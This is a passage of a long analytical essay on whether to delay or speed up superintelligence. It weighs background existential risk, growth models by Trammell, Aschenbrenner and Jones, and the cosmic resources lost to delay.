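Nuclear arsenals are a state risk too, but the hazard varies greatly from year to year. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the 1962 Cuban crisis at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand caused human extinction, the risk in that year was at least 1 in 3,000. Ord estimates the risk of existential catastrophe from nuclear war at 1 in 1,000 over a century, so 1962 would have been as dangerous as more than thirty average years. Ord told Fitch in an interview that ruling out war between great powers might remove a tenth of this century's existential risk. People can therefore reduce state risk without AI, and doing so makes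 delaying AI less risky.

Engineered pandemics have features of both state risk and transition risk. Each new method of altering a virus brings a transition risk, because nobody knows beforehand how dangerous the method will be. Once thousands of people can use it, the risk that one of them will cause a pandemic with it accumulates each year.

Creating the first superintelligence is the clearest example of a transition risk. If there is a single launch with a quick result, either the system escapes control and causes a catastrophe, or it works and the danger largely passes. The actual transition may be more complicated.

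The EA Forum page observes that natural dangers are mostly state risks and human-made ones mostly transition risks. Since human-made dangers make up most of the total, it concludes that most existential risk is transition risk. Nuclear arsenals are a human-made state risk, but on Ord's figures they add too little to the total to change that conclusion.

### The break-even rule

Let p be the risk of existential catastrophe if AI launches now, and h the yearly hazard from everything else. Assume that a successful launch ends all other dangers. Launching now gives a chance of success of 1 − p. Waiting a year gives (1 − h)(1 − p′), where p′ is the AI risk a year later. Waiting is better when

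(1 − h)(1 − p′) > 1 − p.

A delay reduces the total risk of catastrophe only if it lowers p, the probability that AI causes one, by more than about h(1 − p), where h is the small probability of a catastrophe during the wait. The factor 1 − p appears because a catastrophe during the wait adds to the total risk only in cases where AI would not have caused one anyway. So the more dangerous AI is, the less safety progress is needed to justify a delay.

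The natural part of h is very small. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) estimates its maximum from how long humans have survived. With a constant yearly extinction rate μ, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). At a rate of 1 in 14,000, a species would have about a one in a million chance of lasting the 200,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has existed. The rate is therefore almost certainly lower, and probably below 1 in 87,000. If the record covers the two million years of the genus *Homo*, the rate is probably below 1 in 870,000.

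Only survivors can do this calculation, which could bias it. If intelligent observers take a long time to evolve, they will always look back on a long record of survival, even when extinction is common. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find that this bias is usually small, because on a dangerous planet the few species that produced observers would mostly have done so unusually fast. In their main model, correcting for it at most roughly doubles the bounds. They consider it implausible that observers need a fixed period of nearly 200,000 years to appear, but if so, the correction could be much larger. The bounds also fit the fossil record, which contains 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years.

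None of this applies to dangers that earlier humans didn't face. For those, *The Precipice* gives Ord's own estimates of the chance of existential catastrophe over a century:

- 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, and the same for unforeseen human-made dangers
- 1 in 50 for other human-made dangers
- 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage
- 1 in 10,000 each for naturally arising pandemics and for all other natural dangers combined

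If these dangers are independent, their combined risk is about 8.7 percent a century. Spread evenly, that is a hazard of 0.091 percent a year, or about 1 in 1,100. Ord estimates the risk from unaligned AI at 1 in 10. This section also uses his estimate as the launch risk, although it allows for the possibility that nobody builds such AI this century.

| Dangers other than AI | Yearly hazard | Fall in a 10% AI risk needed to justify one more year | Years to remove the AI risk at that pace |
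|---|---|---|---|
| Natural, probable upper limit | 1 in 870,000 | 0.0001 points | 97,000 |
| Natural, almost certain upper limit | 1 in 14,000 | 0.0064 points | 1,600 |
| Ord's nuclear, environmental and natural dangers | 1 in 31,000 | 0.0029 points | 3,500 |
| All Ord's dangers except AI | 1 in 1,100 | 0.082 points | 120 |

Natural dangers are thus no reason to hurry. If they were the only risk of waiting, another year's delay would be justified even if safety research needed 97,000 years to finish. With all of Ord's dangers included, a year's delay has to lower the AI risk from 10 percent to about 9.92 percent, which is still a modest requirement.

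The last row depends almost entirely on engineered pandemics and on unforeseen or loosely specified dangers, for which the evidence is weakest. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes Ord's warning that the numbers only "show the right order of magnitude". If the true hazard is ten times higher, the AI risk has to fall by 0.82 percentage points a year to offset it, so research that would take more than about 12 years to remove the AI risk is too slow.

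In *The Precipice Revisited* (2024), Ord judged that since *The Precipice*, climate risk had fallen, nuclear risk had risen, and some developments had raised pandemic risk while others had lowered it. The nuclear change hardly affects the rule, because even a tenfold rise in his nuclear estimate would raise the yearly hazard only from 0.091 to 0.10 percent.

### Where the same research favours speed

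Other estimates of the background danger can reverse the answer. Open Philanthropy tested the idea with a survey of attendees at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks. The median respondent saw a 19 percent chance of human extinction by 2100, including 5 points from AI. Spreading the other 14 points evenly from 2015 to 2100 gives 0.16 points a year. Getting AI a year sooner therefore lowers total risk unless the hurry raises the AI risk from 5 percent to more than about 5.16 percent, a relative increase of 3.3 percent.

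In one example, 20 more years of research would halve the AI risk from 5 to 2.5 percent, an average reduction of 0.125 percentage points a year. That is below the threshold of 0.16 points, so faster AI progress would make humanity safer. With Ord's hazard, the threshold at a 5 percent AI risk is only 0.087 points, so the same research would justify waiting. Open Philanthropy had little confidence in the survey's numbers and suspected that the respondents were unusually worried. It concluded that the net effect of faster AI progress on total risk was unclear.

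In *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, Kenzi Amodei makes a more speculative argument that Bostrom may underestimate state risk. There are about 10^22 stars within view and no sign that anyone has settled space, so some step between a star's formation and a spacefaring civilisation, known as the Great Filter, must be extremely hard. If the filter lies ahead of humanity, something usually destroys civilisations at about our stage. The cause is probably not AI that spreads through space, since such an AI would be as visible as the civilisation that built it.

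A 50 percent chance of such a disaster within a century would mean a hazard of 0.69 percent a year. Waiting would then be justified only if it reduced a 10 percent AI risk by at least 0.62 percentage points a year. But the hard step may be the origin of life, which humanity is already past. A commenter pointed out that AI could destroy its makers without ever leaving their planet. And if building AI reliably got civilisations through the filter, some earlier civilisation should have built it and become visible, so the argument gives little reason to expect hurrying to help.

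The rule can also be applied to a longer delay, such as the proposal to delay superintelligence to 2040 that Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July. At Ord's hazard, ten more years of waiting carry a 0.9 percent chance of some other catastrophe. The delay reduces the overall risk if it lowers a 10 percent AI risk to less than 9.2 percent. If the risk at full speed is 75 percent, as in the AI Futures Project's earlier example, a fall to 74.7 percent is enough. With ten times Ord's hazard, the 10 percent risk would have to fall to less than 1.4 percent, but the 75 percent risk only to about 72.6 percent. People who think AI is very dangerous therefore have little reason to worry about state risk, while those who think it fairly safe may have good reason to.

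### How long to wait

Safety research probably has diminishing returns, since researchers solve the easiest problems first. Reducing the risk from 2 percent to 1 percent may take far longer than reducing it from 50 to 49. In the opening section's example, as in Binder's deployment model, research removes a constant fraction of the remaining risk each year, so the yearly reduction shrinks as the risk falls.

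If the risk falls in this way at a continuous rate r, the best time to launch is when the risk reaches h / (h + r). The table starts from a 10 percent AI risk and uses Ord's hazard of 0.091 percent a year for h.

| Share of remaining AI risk removed each year | Risk at which to launch | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.13% | 6 years |
| 10% | 0.9% | 23 years |
| 2% | 4.3% | 42 years |
| 1% | 8.3% | 18 years |
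| 0.5% | 15% | None |

The optimal delay is longest when research is fairly slow, because fast research is done early and very slow research isn't worth waiting for. This is why, in Binder's model, risks of a few percent are worth accepting even for someone who cares only about humanity's long-run survival.

The best wait varies much less than the hazard does. If research removes 10 percent of the risk from AI each year and the only other dangers are natural, at 1 in 870,000 a year, the best wait is 87 years. That hazard is about 800 times lower than Ord's estimate, but the wait is less than four times as long as it would be under his estimate.

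Governments and companies may want to launch sooner, because they care about their own survival as well as humanity's. If research removes a tenth of the risk each year, a government that sees a 1 percent chance each year of being destroyed in a war would launch once the risk fell to 8.7 percent. Binder warns that publishing a safety technique could therefore backfire. If the technique cuts the risk from 12 to 6 percent, that government will launch at once, although humanity would do better to wait. Without the technique, the government in this model would have launched about three years later, at the higher risk of 8.7 percent, so the technique raises total risk only if someone more careful would otherwise have launched first.

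The model also implies that humanity should eventually launch any AI, however dangerous, because a constant hazard makes extinction certain in the end. That conclusion fails if the hazard declines. If Ord's hazard halved every 50 years, humanity would have about a 94 percent chance of surviving forever without superintelligence, so survival alone would never justify an AI risk above about 6 percent. (Trammell and Aschenbrenner's growth model, in the next section, lets the hazard depend on progress.)

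### Dangers that AI leaves behind or creates

The break-even rule assumes that AI ends every other danger. If some remain, h should be the yearly hazard before launch minus the yearly hazard afterwards. Open Philanthropy thought that advanced AI might make biological weapons much less dangerous while nuclear weapons remained as destructive. If AI removed only half of Ord's hazard, the fall in a 10 percent AI risk needed to justify delay would halve to 0.041 percentage points per year of delay. If AI made the world more dangerous overall, there would be no state-risk argument for speed.

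A successful launch could begin a long period in which powerful AI exists but nobody governs it well, which would itself be a state risk. *'The AI Dilemma'*, a 2024 summary for non-economists, describes a model by the economist Charles Jones that treats AI partly in this way. In the model, society can leave AI switched on for as long as it likes. While AI is on, the economy grows faster, but humanity runs a risk of extinction every year.

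If bad governance carried a 1 percent risk of catastrophe each year, twenty years of it would carry an 18 percent risk. A 10 percent risk at launch would bring the total to 26 percent. If a year of preparation before launch shortened the period of bad governance by a year, it would lower the total risk by about 0.7 percentage points, roughly ten times the risk added by another year of exposure to Ord's other dangers. But if governments can learn to manage powerful AI only by living with it, delay would not shorten that period.

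The period just before launch could also become more dangerous. Bostrom mentions swarms of autonomous drones, AI that helps people make new bioweapons, and international tension high enough to start a major war. He thinks a sudden change in background danger around that time is more likely to be an increase, which favours a short pause. On his schedule of safety progress from the section on overhang, with a starting risk of 20 percent, raising the background hazard from 0.2 to 0.5 percent a year shortens the best pause for the long-run future from 6.3 years to about 4.5. A hazard of 0.6 to about 3 percent a year shortens it to 1.3 years. State risk is therefore a better argument against a long pause just before superintelligence than against slower progress earlier on.

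### One transition or many

Bostrom thinks superintelligence might arrive through a continuous series of advances and deployments rather than a single launch, but that the same considerations would apply. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from Forethought, argues that rapid progress would bring many separate challenges. It rejects the common view that everything depends on aligning AI once, after which AI solves all other problems.

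Five steps with a 2 percent risk each are together about as dangerous as one step with a 10 percent risk. People can learn from each step, which they can't do with a single launch. But a pause may make only one of the five safer. At Ord's hazard, such a pause has to remove about 4.5 percent of that step's risk each year to justify the delay, whereas a pause before a single 10 percent step has to remove only 0.8 percent. Waiting is therefore much easier to justify for general research that makes every later step safer than for a test that applies to one model.

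### The order in which technologies arrive

An average hazard also doesn't show when dangerous technologies appear. In Open Philanthropy's example, advanced AI would arrive in 2050 and atomically precise manufacturing, which builds objects atom by atom, in 2060. Speeding up AI would not reduce the danger from atomically precise manufacturing, because AI was already going to come first. By the same reasoning, delaying AI by up to ten years wouldn't increase that danger, but delaying it by eleven might.

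Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that the order in which AI and a dangerous manufacturing technology arrive can matter more than the overall speed of progress. If aligned AI comes first, it can help people handle the manufacturing technology safely, but the manufacturing technology may do little to make AI safe. For illustration, suppose AI carries a 10 percent risk and the manufacturing technology carries a 5 percent risk that aligned AI would eliminate. The total risk is then 10 percent if AI comes first and 14.5 percent if it comes second. Speeding up both technologies equally does not change their order or this difference in risk.

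Speeding up AI is one way to make it arrive before the other technology, but in this example the benefit disappears if the rush raises the AI risk to 14.5 percent. Slowing the other technology achieves the same order without reducing the time for alignment research. Bostrom uses the term "differential technological development" for the general strategy of slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. This strategy requires a way to slow the dangerous technology, which may be as hard as slowing AI.

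The best order for developing technologies is sometimes unclear. Brain emulation, a working computer copy of a human brain, might be safer than other AI because it could inherit human values. But as *Superintelligence 27* explains, people might then face a second transition, from emulations to other AI. If emulation carried a 5 percent risk and going straight to other AI carried a 10 percent risk, the emulation route would be safer only if the second transition carried a risk below about 5.3 percent.

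Protective technologies can also come before superintelligence. *Preparing for Launch*, from the American think tank Institute for Progress, looks at the order in which technologies should be developed and finds that too few projects use AI to build things that help defenders more than attackers. Better defences against disease would directly lower the hazard of waiting. For example, halving the risk Ord estimates for engineered pandemics would cut the yearly hazard from all dangers other than AI by almost a fifth.

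## Growth models in which faster progress lowers total risk

The break-even rule in the previous section treats the danger from everything except AI as fixed. But many of those dangers depend on what people have invented, and later inventions could make them larger or smaller. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) build a model in which the hazard rate depends on the level of technology. They conclude that people who care about long-run survival should usually want faster progress.

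### A hazard that depends on technology

Let A be the level of technology and δ(A) the yearly hazard of a human-made existential catastrophe at that level. The cumulative risk is the area under a graph of the hazard over time, X = ∫ δ(A) dt. The chance that civilisation never suffers such a catastrophe is e^(−X).

To see the effect of speed, add up the same area by level of technology instead of by date. If technology advances at speed dA/dt, civilisation spends dA ÷ (dA/dt) years on each small step dA, so

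X = ∫ δ(A) ÷ (dA/dt) dA.

Doubling the speed of progress halves the time civilisation spends at each level of technology, and therefore halves the risk at that level. Civilisation reaches dangerous technology sooner but also moves past it sooner.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that civilisation must pass through three stages before it reaches technology that makes it completely safe.

| Stage | Yearly hazard | Years at normal speed | Added to X | Years at double speed | Added to X |
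|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 50 | 0.05 | 25 | 0.025 |
| 2 | 0.5% | 40 | 0.20 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.2% | 50 | 0.10 | 25 | 0.05 |
| Total | | 140 | 0.35 | 70 | 0.175 |
| Chance of survival | | | 70% | | 84% |

If only stage 1 goes twice as fast, the chance of survival still rises, from 70 to 72 percent. But people living between years 25 and 50 would face five times the hazard they otherwise would have, and might reasonably think the acceleration was a mistake.

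If we stopped forever in stage 1, the cumulative risk would match that of the whole journey after 350 years. It would then keep growing, and the chance of surviving 10,000 years is about 1 in 22,000. As in Binder's model, a constant hazard eventually makes catastrophe certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard might be lower than today's, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and after enough repetitions one would presumably end in catastrophe.

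A temporary pause does much less harm. A one-year halt lowers the chance of survival, in relative terms, by about 0.1 percent in stage 1 and 0.5 percent in stage 2.

The argument also requires the hazard to fall towards zero eventually, and quickly enough. If it stayed at 1 percent a year after stage 3, catastrophe would be certain however fast progress was. Progress would also shorten civilisation's average lifespan, from 1,000 years if civilisation stopped in stage 1 to about 190 years if it went through the stages.

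### How wealth could buy safety

Nothing so far gives a reason to expect the hazard to fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore add a planner who decides how much consumption society gives up for safety, for example by banning a risky process or paying for early detection of pandemics. Consumption is C = A × x, where x is the share of possible consumption that people keep. The hazard is

δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β, with β > α > 0 and β > 1,

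where δ̄ sets the overall scale. The exponents α and β are elasticities: a 1 percent rise in technology raises the hazard by about α percent, and a 1 percent cut in x lowers it by about β percent. A positive α means that new technology makes the world more dangerous unless people respond. The condition β > α means that they can lower the hazard by holding consumption steady and spending all further gains on safety. The condition β > 1 gives safety spending diminishing returns.

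With α = 1 and β = 2, doubling technology doubles the hazard if people consume everything they can. If they keep consumption at its old level, x is one half and the hazard falls to half of what it was. They could also set x at about 0.71, which raises consumption by 41 percent and leaves the hazard unchanged.

The planner's choice depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At γ = 1, known as log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. Above 1, the gains shrink towards a ceiling. Once it is worth paying for safety at all, the best policy satisfies

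C^(1−γ) = β × δ × v,

where v is the value the planner places on civilisation's future. The left side is the benefit of a proportional increase in consumption, and the right side is the cost of the hazard it adds. If γ is 1.5 and consumption quadruples, the left side halves. Since v is eventually close to a ceiling, the hazard has to halve as well. A society that keeps getting richer therefore drives the hazard towards zero, fast enough to have some chance of surviving forever. If γ is 1 or less, the hazard falls too slowly or not at all, and catastrophe is certain.

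Poor societies in this model spend nothing on safety, so the hazard rises with technology, then falls once people are rich enough to care more about safety than about further consumption. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve, and some claim to have found one for pollution. Faster growth brings the safer period forward. Expecting faster growth also gives the planner more to lose, which can justify more safety spending today.

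Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate the curve from 1949, when nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, with 2 percent growth, a 2 percent discount rate and γ = 1.5. In the simulation, the hazard is about 0.1 percent a year today and rises for roughly another 25 years before it falls. Civilisation has about a 65 percent chance of surviving from now on, and a sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. They chose some of the parameters to make the graph clear, so the date of the peak isn't a forecast.

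In the same simulation, halting all technology for one year now would lower the chance of survival by about 0.065 percentage points, or 0.1 percent in proportional terms. That is close to the 0.091 percent yearly hazard from Ord's estimates in the previous section. So the model gives a better reason to expect safety later, but its estimate of the harm from a short delay is not much higher than the break-even rule's.

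Longtermists could also try to make governments more patient. In the simulation's distant future, making society permanently 10 percent richer lowers the hazard by about 2 percent, while dividing the planner's discount rate by 1.1 lowers it by about 7 percent.

### When acceleration raises the risk

The result applies when everything that affects the hazard speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which safety policy improves over time at a rate that doesn't depend on technology. The hazard is A ÷ (1 + t)², where A is the level of technology and t is time. If technology stays at A = 1, the cumulative hazard X is 1 and the chance of survival is 37 percent. If technology grows with the square root of 1 + t, X is 2 and the chance falls to 14 percent. If it grows in proportion to 1 + t or faster, catastrophe is certain.

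Faster progress can lower the chance of survival in the three-stage example in the same way. Suppose stages 2 and 3 end on fixed dates because they depend on slow changes in international institutions. Rushing through stage 1 then lengthens stage 2 from 40 to 65 years, and the chance of survival falls from 70 to 64 percent.

Speed itself can also be dangerous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner represent this transition risk by multiplying the hazard by (dA/dt)^ζ. If policy doesn't respond, going through a stage twice as fast multiplies the total risk of that stage by 2^(ζ−1). The risk halves when ζ is 0, stays the same when ζ is 1 and doubles when ζ is 2.

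A good policy response strengthens the case for acceleration. With the simulation's β and γ, the value of ζ above which a brief acceleration adds risk rises from 1 to 5. But this applies only once society has begun to give up consumption for safety, which in the simulation is still about 25 years away. The result also relies on safety measures that cover many experiments at once, such as wastewater testing, which can detect a dangerous virus from any laboratory. Protective equipment doesn't meet this condition, because every laboratory needs its own. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that the overall effect on transition risk is ambiguous.

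In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may easily be high. According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary, this rate can be finite if transition risk rises more than proportionally with the pace of experiments. A positive rate may still be lower than the current one, so the result doesn't establish 2PM's reading that slowing down doesn't reduce long-run risk. If ζ is 2 and the two kinds of risk simply add up, the safest speed is today's speed times the square root of the ratio of state hazard to transition hazard. The safest speed is then half of today's if transition hazard is four times state hazard, and twice today's if it is a quarter of state hazard.

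### Speeding up AI alone

A company that rushes to build superintelligence doesn't speed up lawmaking, treaties or alignment research by the same amount, so its situation is closer to the fixed-calendar counterexample than to a balanced acceleration. The best reason to apply the main result to AI anyway is that advanced AI could speed up research of every kind, including research on vaccines and AI safety. But much of that help would come only after the dangerous launch, when alignment must already work.

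*AI acceleration*, an article in the newsletter Faster, please!, uses the model to argue that slowing AI may be the biggest risk. In its example, ten steps towards safe AI involve less exposure to danger if they take five years instead of twenty. This is true if the risk is 1 percent a year, because the total is then 5 percent instead of 18. But if each step carries a 1 percent risk, the total is about 10 percent at either speed, and if hurrying doubles the risk of each step, the fast route carries an 18 percent risk. Creating superintelligence is mainly a transition risk, so the last two calculations fit it better.

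A commenter in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* objected that stopping might be better if today's risk is low and a very high peak lies ahead. A permanent stop at any positive hazard would still end in catastrophe, but a pause could lower the peak. In the three-stage example, a ten-year pause in stage 1 reduces the chance of survival by about 1 percent. The pause raises the overall chance of survival if people use the time to cut the hazard in stage 2 from 0.5 percent to less than 0.475 percent a year.

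Trammell and Aschenbrenner don't oppose regulating dangerous technology. Growth lowers risk in their model partly because it brings strict regulation sooner. They say their results don't support the view, which some might read in the investor Marc Andreessen's writing, that society should never give up much consumption for safety. They favour well-targeted measures that do little to slow general progress. A short pause before launching superintelligence might qualify, since other research could continue, but a ban that prevented most future growth would not. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) likewise suggests that favouring protective technologies over dangerous ones for a few years could be quite valuable if transformative AI is near.

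The model's planner may also be a poor guide to what governments will do. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley that $400 billion of well-chosen spending would cut the risk of existential catastrophe over the next decade from 1.85 percent to 1.75 percent or less. That spending is 0.064 percent of the decade's consumption, and it buys a 5 percent relative fall in risk. This implies a β of at least 87, whereas the simulation uses 2. With a β of 87, the simulation's planner would have started buying safety in 1949. If the estimate is roughly right, governments have passed up very cheap safety for decades.

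A commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a discussion of a 2019 draft, pointed out that fear of conquest can make countries pursue dangerous technology however high their consumption is. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) also find, in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, that the danger from AGI depends on market structure and institutions. Wealth may therefore do little to improve safety while developers are racing.

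### The "time of perils"

The astronomer Carl Sagan called the present a "time of perils", in which humanity has technology that could destroy it but has not yet learned to control that technology. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that longtermists rely on this period being short and humanity being very safe afterwards, and that they have not given good reasons to expect either.

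In his calculations, the value of reducing risk depends heavily on it. Suppose the risk of extinction is 20 percent per century during the time of perils, and someone cuts this century's risk by a tenth, to 18 percent. If every century of human life has the same value, the cut is worth the following number of centuries.

| Risk per century afterwards | Perils last 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
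|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 27 | 0.1 |

If the perils never end, the cut is worth a tenth of a century, because another catastrophe will probably follow soon. This weakens both the usual case for delaying AI and the case for speed. Delay is worth much more than the lost time only if the people it saves can expect a long future. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) adds that calculations of the benefit often ignore background risk.

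Thorstad considers the Kuznets curve among the best arguments for a time of perils, but he raises several objections to it. They address Aschenbrenner's earlier solo model, in which producing consumer goods raises the hazard and producing safety goods lowers it. Thorstad argues that the worst dangers, such as rogue AI and bioterrorism, come from technology and not mainly from consumption. He adds that safety research can itself be dangerous. For example, methods of deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also deflect them towards it. He also argues that countries tend to underspend on safety because most of the benefit goes to foreigners and future generations.

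Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply in a footnote that they believe their newer model withstands his criticism. It addresses the first objection, because technology now raises the hazard directly. They also find the same rise and fall with a different hazard function, in which society adds independent safeguards that would all have to fail together. But they still assume that spending can reduce risk enough. If β were no greater than α, people could avoid catastrophe only by letting consumption fall to zero. The objection about underspending also stands, and they accept that bad policy could reverse their result.

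They also have an answer that doesn't depend on policy. If the hazard never falls far enough, catastrophe is certain at any speed, so someone choosing a speed to improve long-run survival can ignore that case. This is a good reason to focus on futures in which humanity becomes safe, even if they are unlikely. But it favours acceleration only if technology brings that safety. If safety comes from institutions that need a certain number of years to mature, the same reasoning favours slowing down. Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that AI itself ends the time of perils, which matters most for the timing of AI.

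### Jones's gamble with extinction

In the Jones model from the previous section, each year of AI use brings faster growth but also a risk of extinction. In the model's simplest form, consumption grows by 10 percent a year and the risk is 1 percent a year. The planner chooses the number of years of AI use, T, to maximise the chance of survival multiplied by the utility of the consumption reached.

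With log utility and today's utility set at 6, which reproduces his results, the planner maximises e^(−0.01T) × (6 + 0.1T). The best T is 1/0.01 − 6/0.1 = 40 years. Higher values of γ give much more cautious answers.

| γ | Years of AI use | Consumption at the end | Extinction risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4.4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times | 2.4% |

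The answers differ because γ determines how much wealth can improve life. At γ = 2, unlimited wealth would raise yearly utility only from 6 to 7, so even unlimited wealth, gained instantly, would justify at most a one-in-seven risk of death. Log utility has no ceiling, so unlimited wealth would justify any risk short of certain death. Jones (2025) reports similar cutoffs for a single gamble on 10 percent growth, with 33 percent for log utility and around 2 percent for a more cautious planner.

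None of these figures depends on discounting the future. The model is static, according to notes on one of Jones's talks (Markus Academy, 2023), so it compares outcomes and not dates. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that the discount rate also cancels out of an earlier Jones model, which compares new technologies to Russian roulette. A higher discount rate reduces the value of one more invention's future benefits and the value of the future lost to extinction by the same proportion. A longtermist with the same utility function who expected the gains to last as long as humanity would therefore give the same answers.

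Jones asks whether to use AI at all, but discounting matters a great deal to the question of when to use it. Most of the economic case for hurrying disappears if next century's welfare counts as much as this year's. Suppose AI carries a 10 percent risk and would raise yearly utility from 6 to 10, as the 55-fold gain does under log utility. With a discount rate ρ, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the AI risk by more than about ρ × (0.9 − 6/10). That threshold is 0.6 percentage points at a discount rate of 2 percent and only 0.003 points at a rate of 0.01 percent.

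Tom Houlden extended Jones's model to include a pause, in *'The AI Dilemma'*. In August 2025 he reported that an error in the code had hidden some of the best solutions, and that under certain settings some pause was better than none. Growiec and Prettner use a related model in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) and conclude that even unlikely catastrophes justify substantial spending on AI safety.

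Faster, please! notes that the planner in Jones's model becomes more willing to take risks if AI would also lengthen lives. This result is less secure for longtermists, because longer lives may add little to the total amount of life if new people would otherwise replace those who died.

The ceiling on utility may not suit longtermists either. It applies to one person's consumption, but a longtermist who adds up welfare across people could think a future with ten times as many equally happy people is ten times as good. If such a future required AI, that longtermist might accept a much higher risk than Jones's cautious planner would to avoid giving up AI forever. But they would accept almost no extra risk to get AI a year earlier, because nearly all of those people could still live if it came a year later.

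## What delay costs in cosmic resources

Another argument for speed is that delay reduces the resources available to humanity's descendants, even if humanity survives. Stars are burning fuel whose energy nobody uses, and the expansion of the universe is carrying galaxies permanently out of reach. If humanity's descendants could one day fill those places with good lives, each year of delay means fewer such lives. The factor r in the formula from the opening section accounts for this loss.

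The argument applies to AI because superintelligence might make interstellar travel possible much sooner. It assumes that delaying AI by a year would delay space settlement by a full year. The loss would be smaller if people were going to wait anyway, for example to build faster spacecraft or to decide what to do with the stars.

### Lives forgone every second

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many people could have lived on the resources that go to waste while humanity stays on Earth. The calculation covers only the roughly 10^13 stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. With technologies that researchers have already outlined, the resources of one star could power about 10^42 computer operations a second. Simulating a human mind takes about 10^17 operations a second, so each star could support 10^25 minds and the supercluster 10^38.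 If each mind lives for about a century, delaying space colonization by a century forgoes 10^38 lives, or roughly 10^29 for every second of delay.

Some people doubt that a simulated mind would be conscious, so Bostrom also gave a figure for biological humans. With 10 billion people around each star, the supercluster would hold 10^23 people, and each second of delay would forgo more than 10^13 lives, over a thousand times the world's present population.

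The argument doesn't depend on utilitarianism. Bostrom thought it would persuade anyone who adds up value across people and counts later lives as much as earlier ones, even if they also value things like friendship or beauty. The reference page *Astronomical waste* points out that later writers often use the phrase for what extinction would destroy, whereas Bostrom meant the loss from delay, which is far smaller.

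### Galaxies moving out of reach

The space between distant galaxies is expanding at an accelerating rate. Ord (2021) calculates in *The Edges of Our Universe* that even a signal sent today at the speed of light could reach only galaxies now within 16.5 billion light-years. That region contains about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5 percent of those in the observable universe. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) gives the same boundary and adds that most galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field are already beyond it.

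The radius of the reachable region shrinks by about one light-year a year. A sphere's volume shrinks proportionally three times as fast as its radius, so the yearly loss is 3 ÷ 16.5 billion, or about one part in five billion. That is three galaxies a year, or thousands of stars every second. In the table, the losses for delays of a million years or more are Ord's, and the others follow from the yearly rate.

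| Delay in setting out | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 in 5 billion |
| 10 years | 1 in 500 million |
| 1,000 years | 1 in 5 million |
| 1 million years | 1 in 5,000 |
| 100 million years | 1 in 50 |
| 1 billion years | 1 in 5 |
| 10 billion years | 4 in 5 |
| 150 billion years | All but 55 galaxies |

The last 55 are the Milky Way and its neighbours, which gravity holds together.

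The proportion of reachable matter lost to delay hardly changes if spacecraft are slower than light, but the total within reach shrinks. At a tenth of the speed of light, travellers could reach only a thousandth as much matter as at light speed. Better engineering can therefore easily make up for a delay. If waiting longer made spacecraft 1 percent faster, the gain in reachable volume would offset a delay of more than 150 million years.

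Unused starlight may matter even less than lost galaxies. Stars turn less than 0.1 percent of their mass into light, while matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7 percent of its mass as light. If a future civilisation could collect that energy, all the light its stars would give off over their lifetimes would be less than 2 percent of the energy it could get from the same matter.

Such a civilisation might even prefer to save its energy for later, because the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information is proportional to temperature, and the universe is cooling. Ord calculates that the same energy could in principle support a trillion times as much computation 500 billion years from now as it can today, although hardware may never work at such low temperatures. A civilisation that planned to wait that long would care how much matter it had secured, but not when it began to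 use it.

These figures assume that dark energy, which drives the acceleration, has a constant density. If it weakened enough for the acceleration to stop, there would be no limit on how many galaxies people could eventually reach. If it grew stronger, the expansion could tear galaxies apart and leave civilisation much less time. Even if only 20 billion years were left, one year would be a twenty-billionth of that time.

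### Why Bostrom chose caution

Bostrom concluded that people should try to make technological development safe rather than fast. He wrote that reducing existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. He didn't set out the arithmetic, but the figure follows from his statement that galaxies last for billions of years.

Suppose a successful civilisation would use cosmic resources at a steady rate for a billion years. With a chance p of success and a delay of D years, the expected value of the future is proportional to

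p × (1,000,000,000 − D).

If waiting raises p from 99 to 100 percent, the two options are equally good when D is 10 million years. If it raises p from 80 to 81 percent, they are equally good when D is about 12.3 million years. The break-even delay is longer for a civilisation that lasts longer, which is why Bostrom could say "over" 10 million years.

By the same calculation, with an 80 percent chance of success, waiting one more year is worthwhile if it raises that chance by more than 0.00000008 percentage points. Ord's figures for galaxies make the required increase even smaller.

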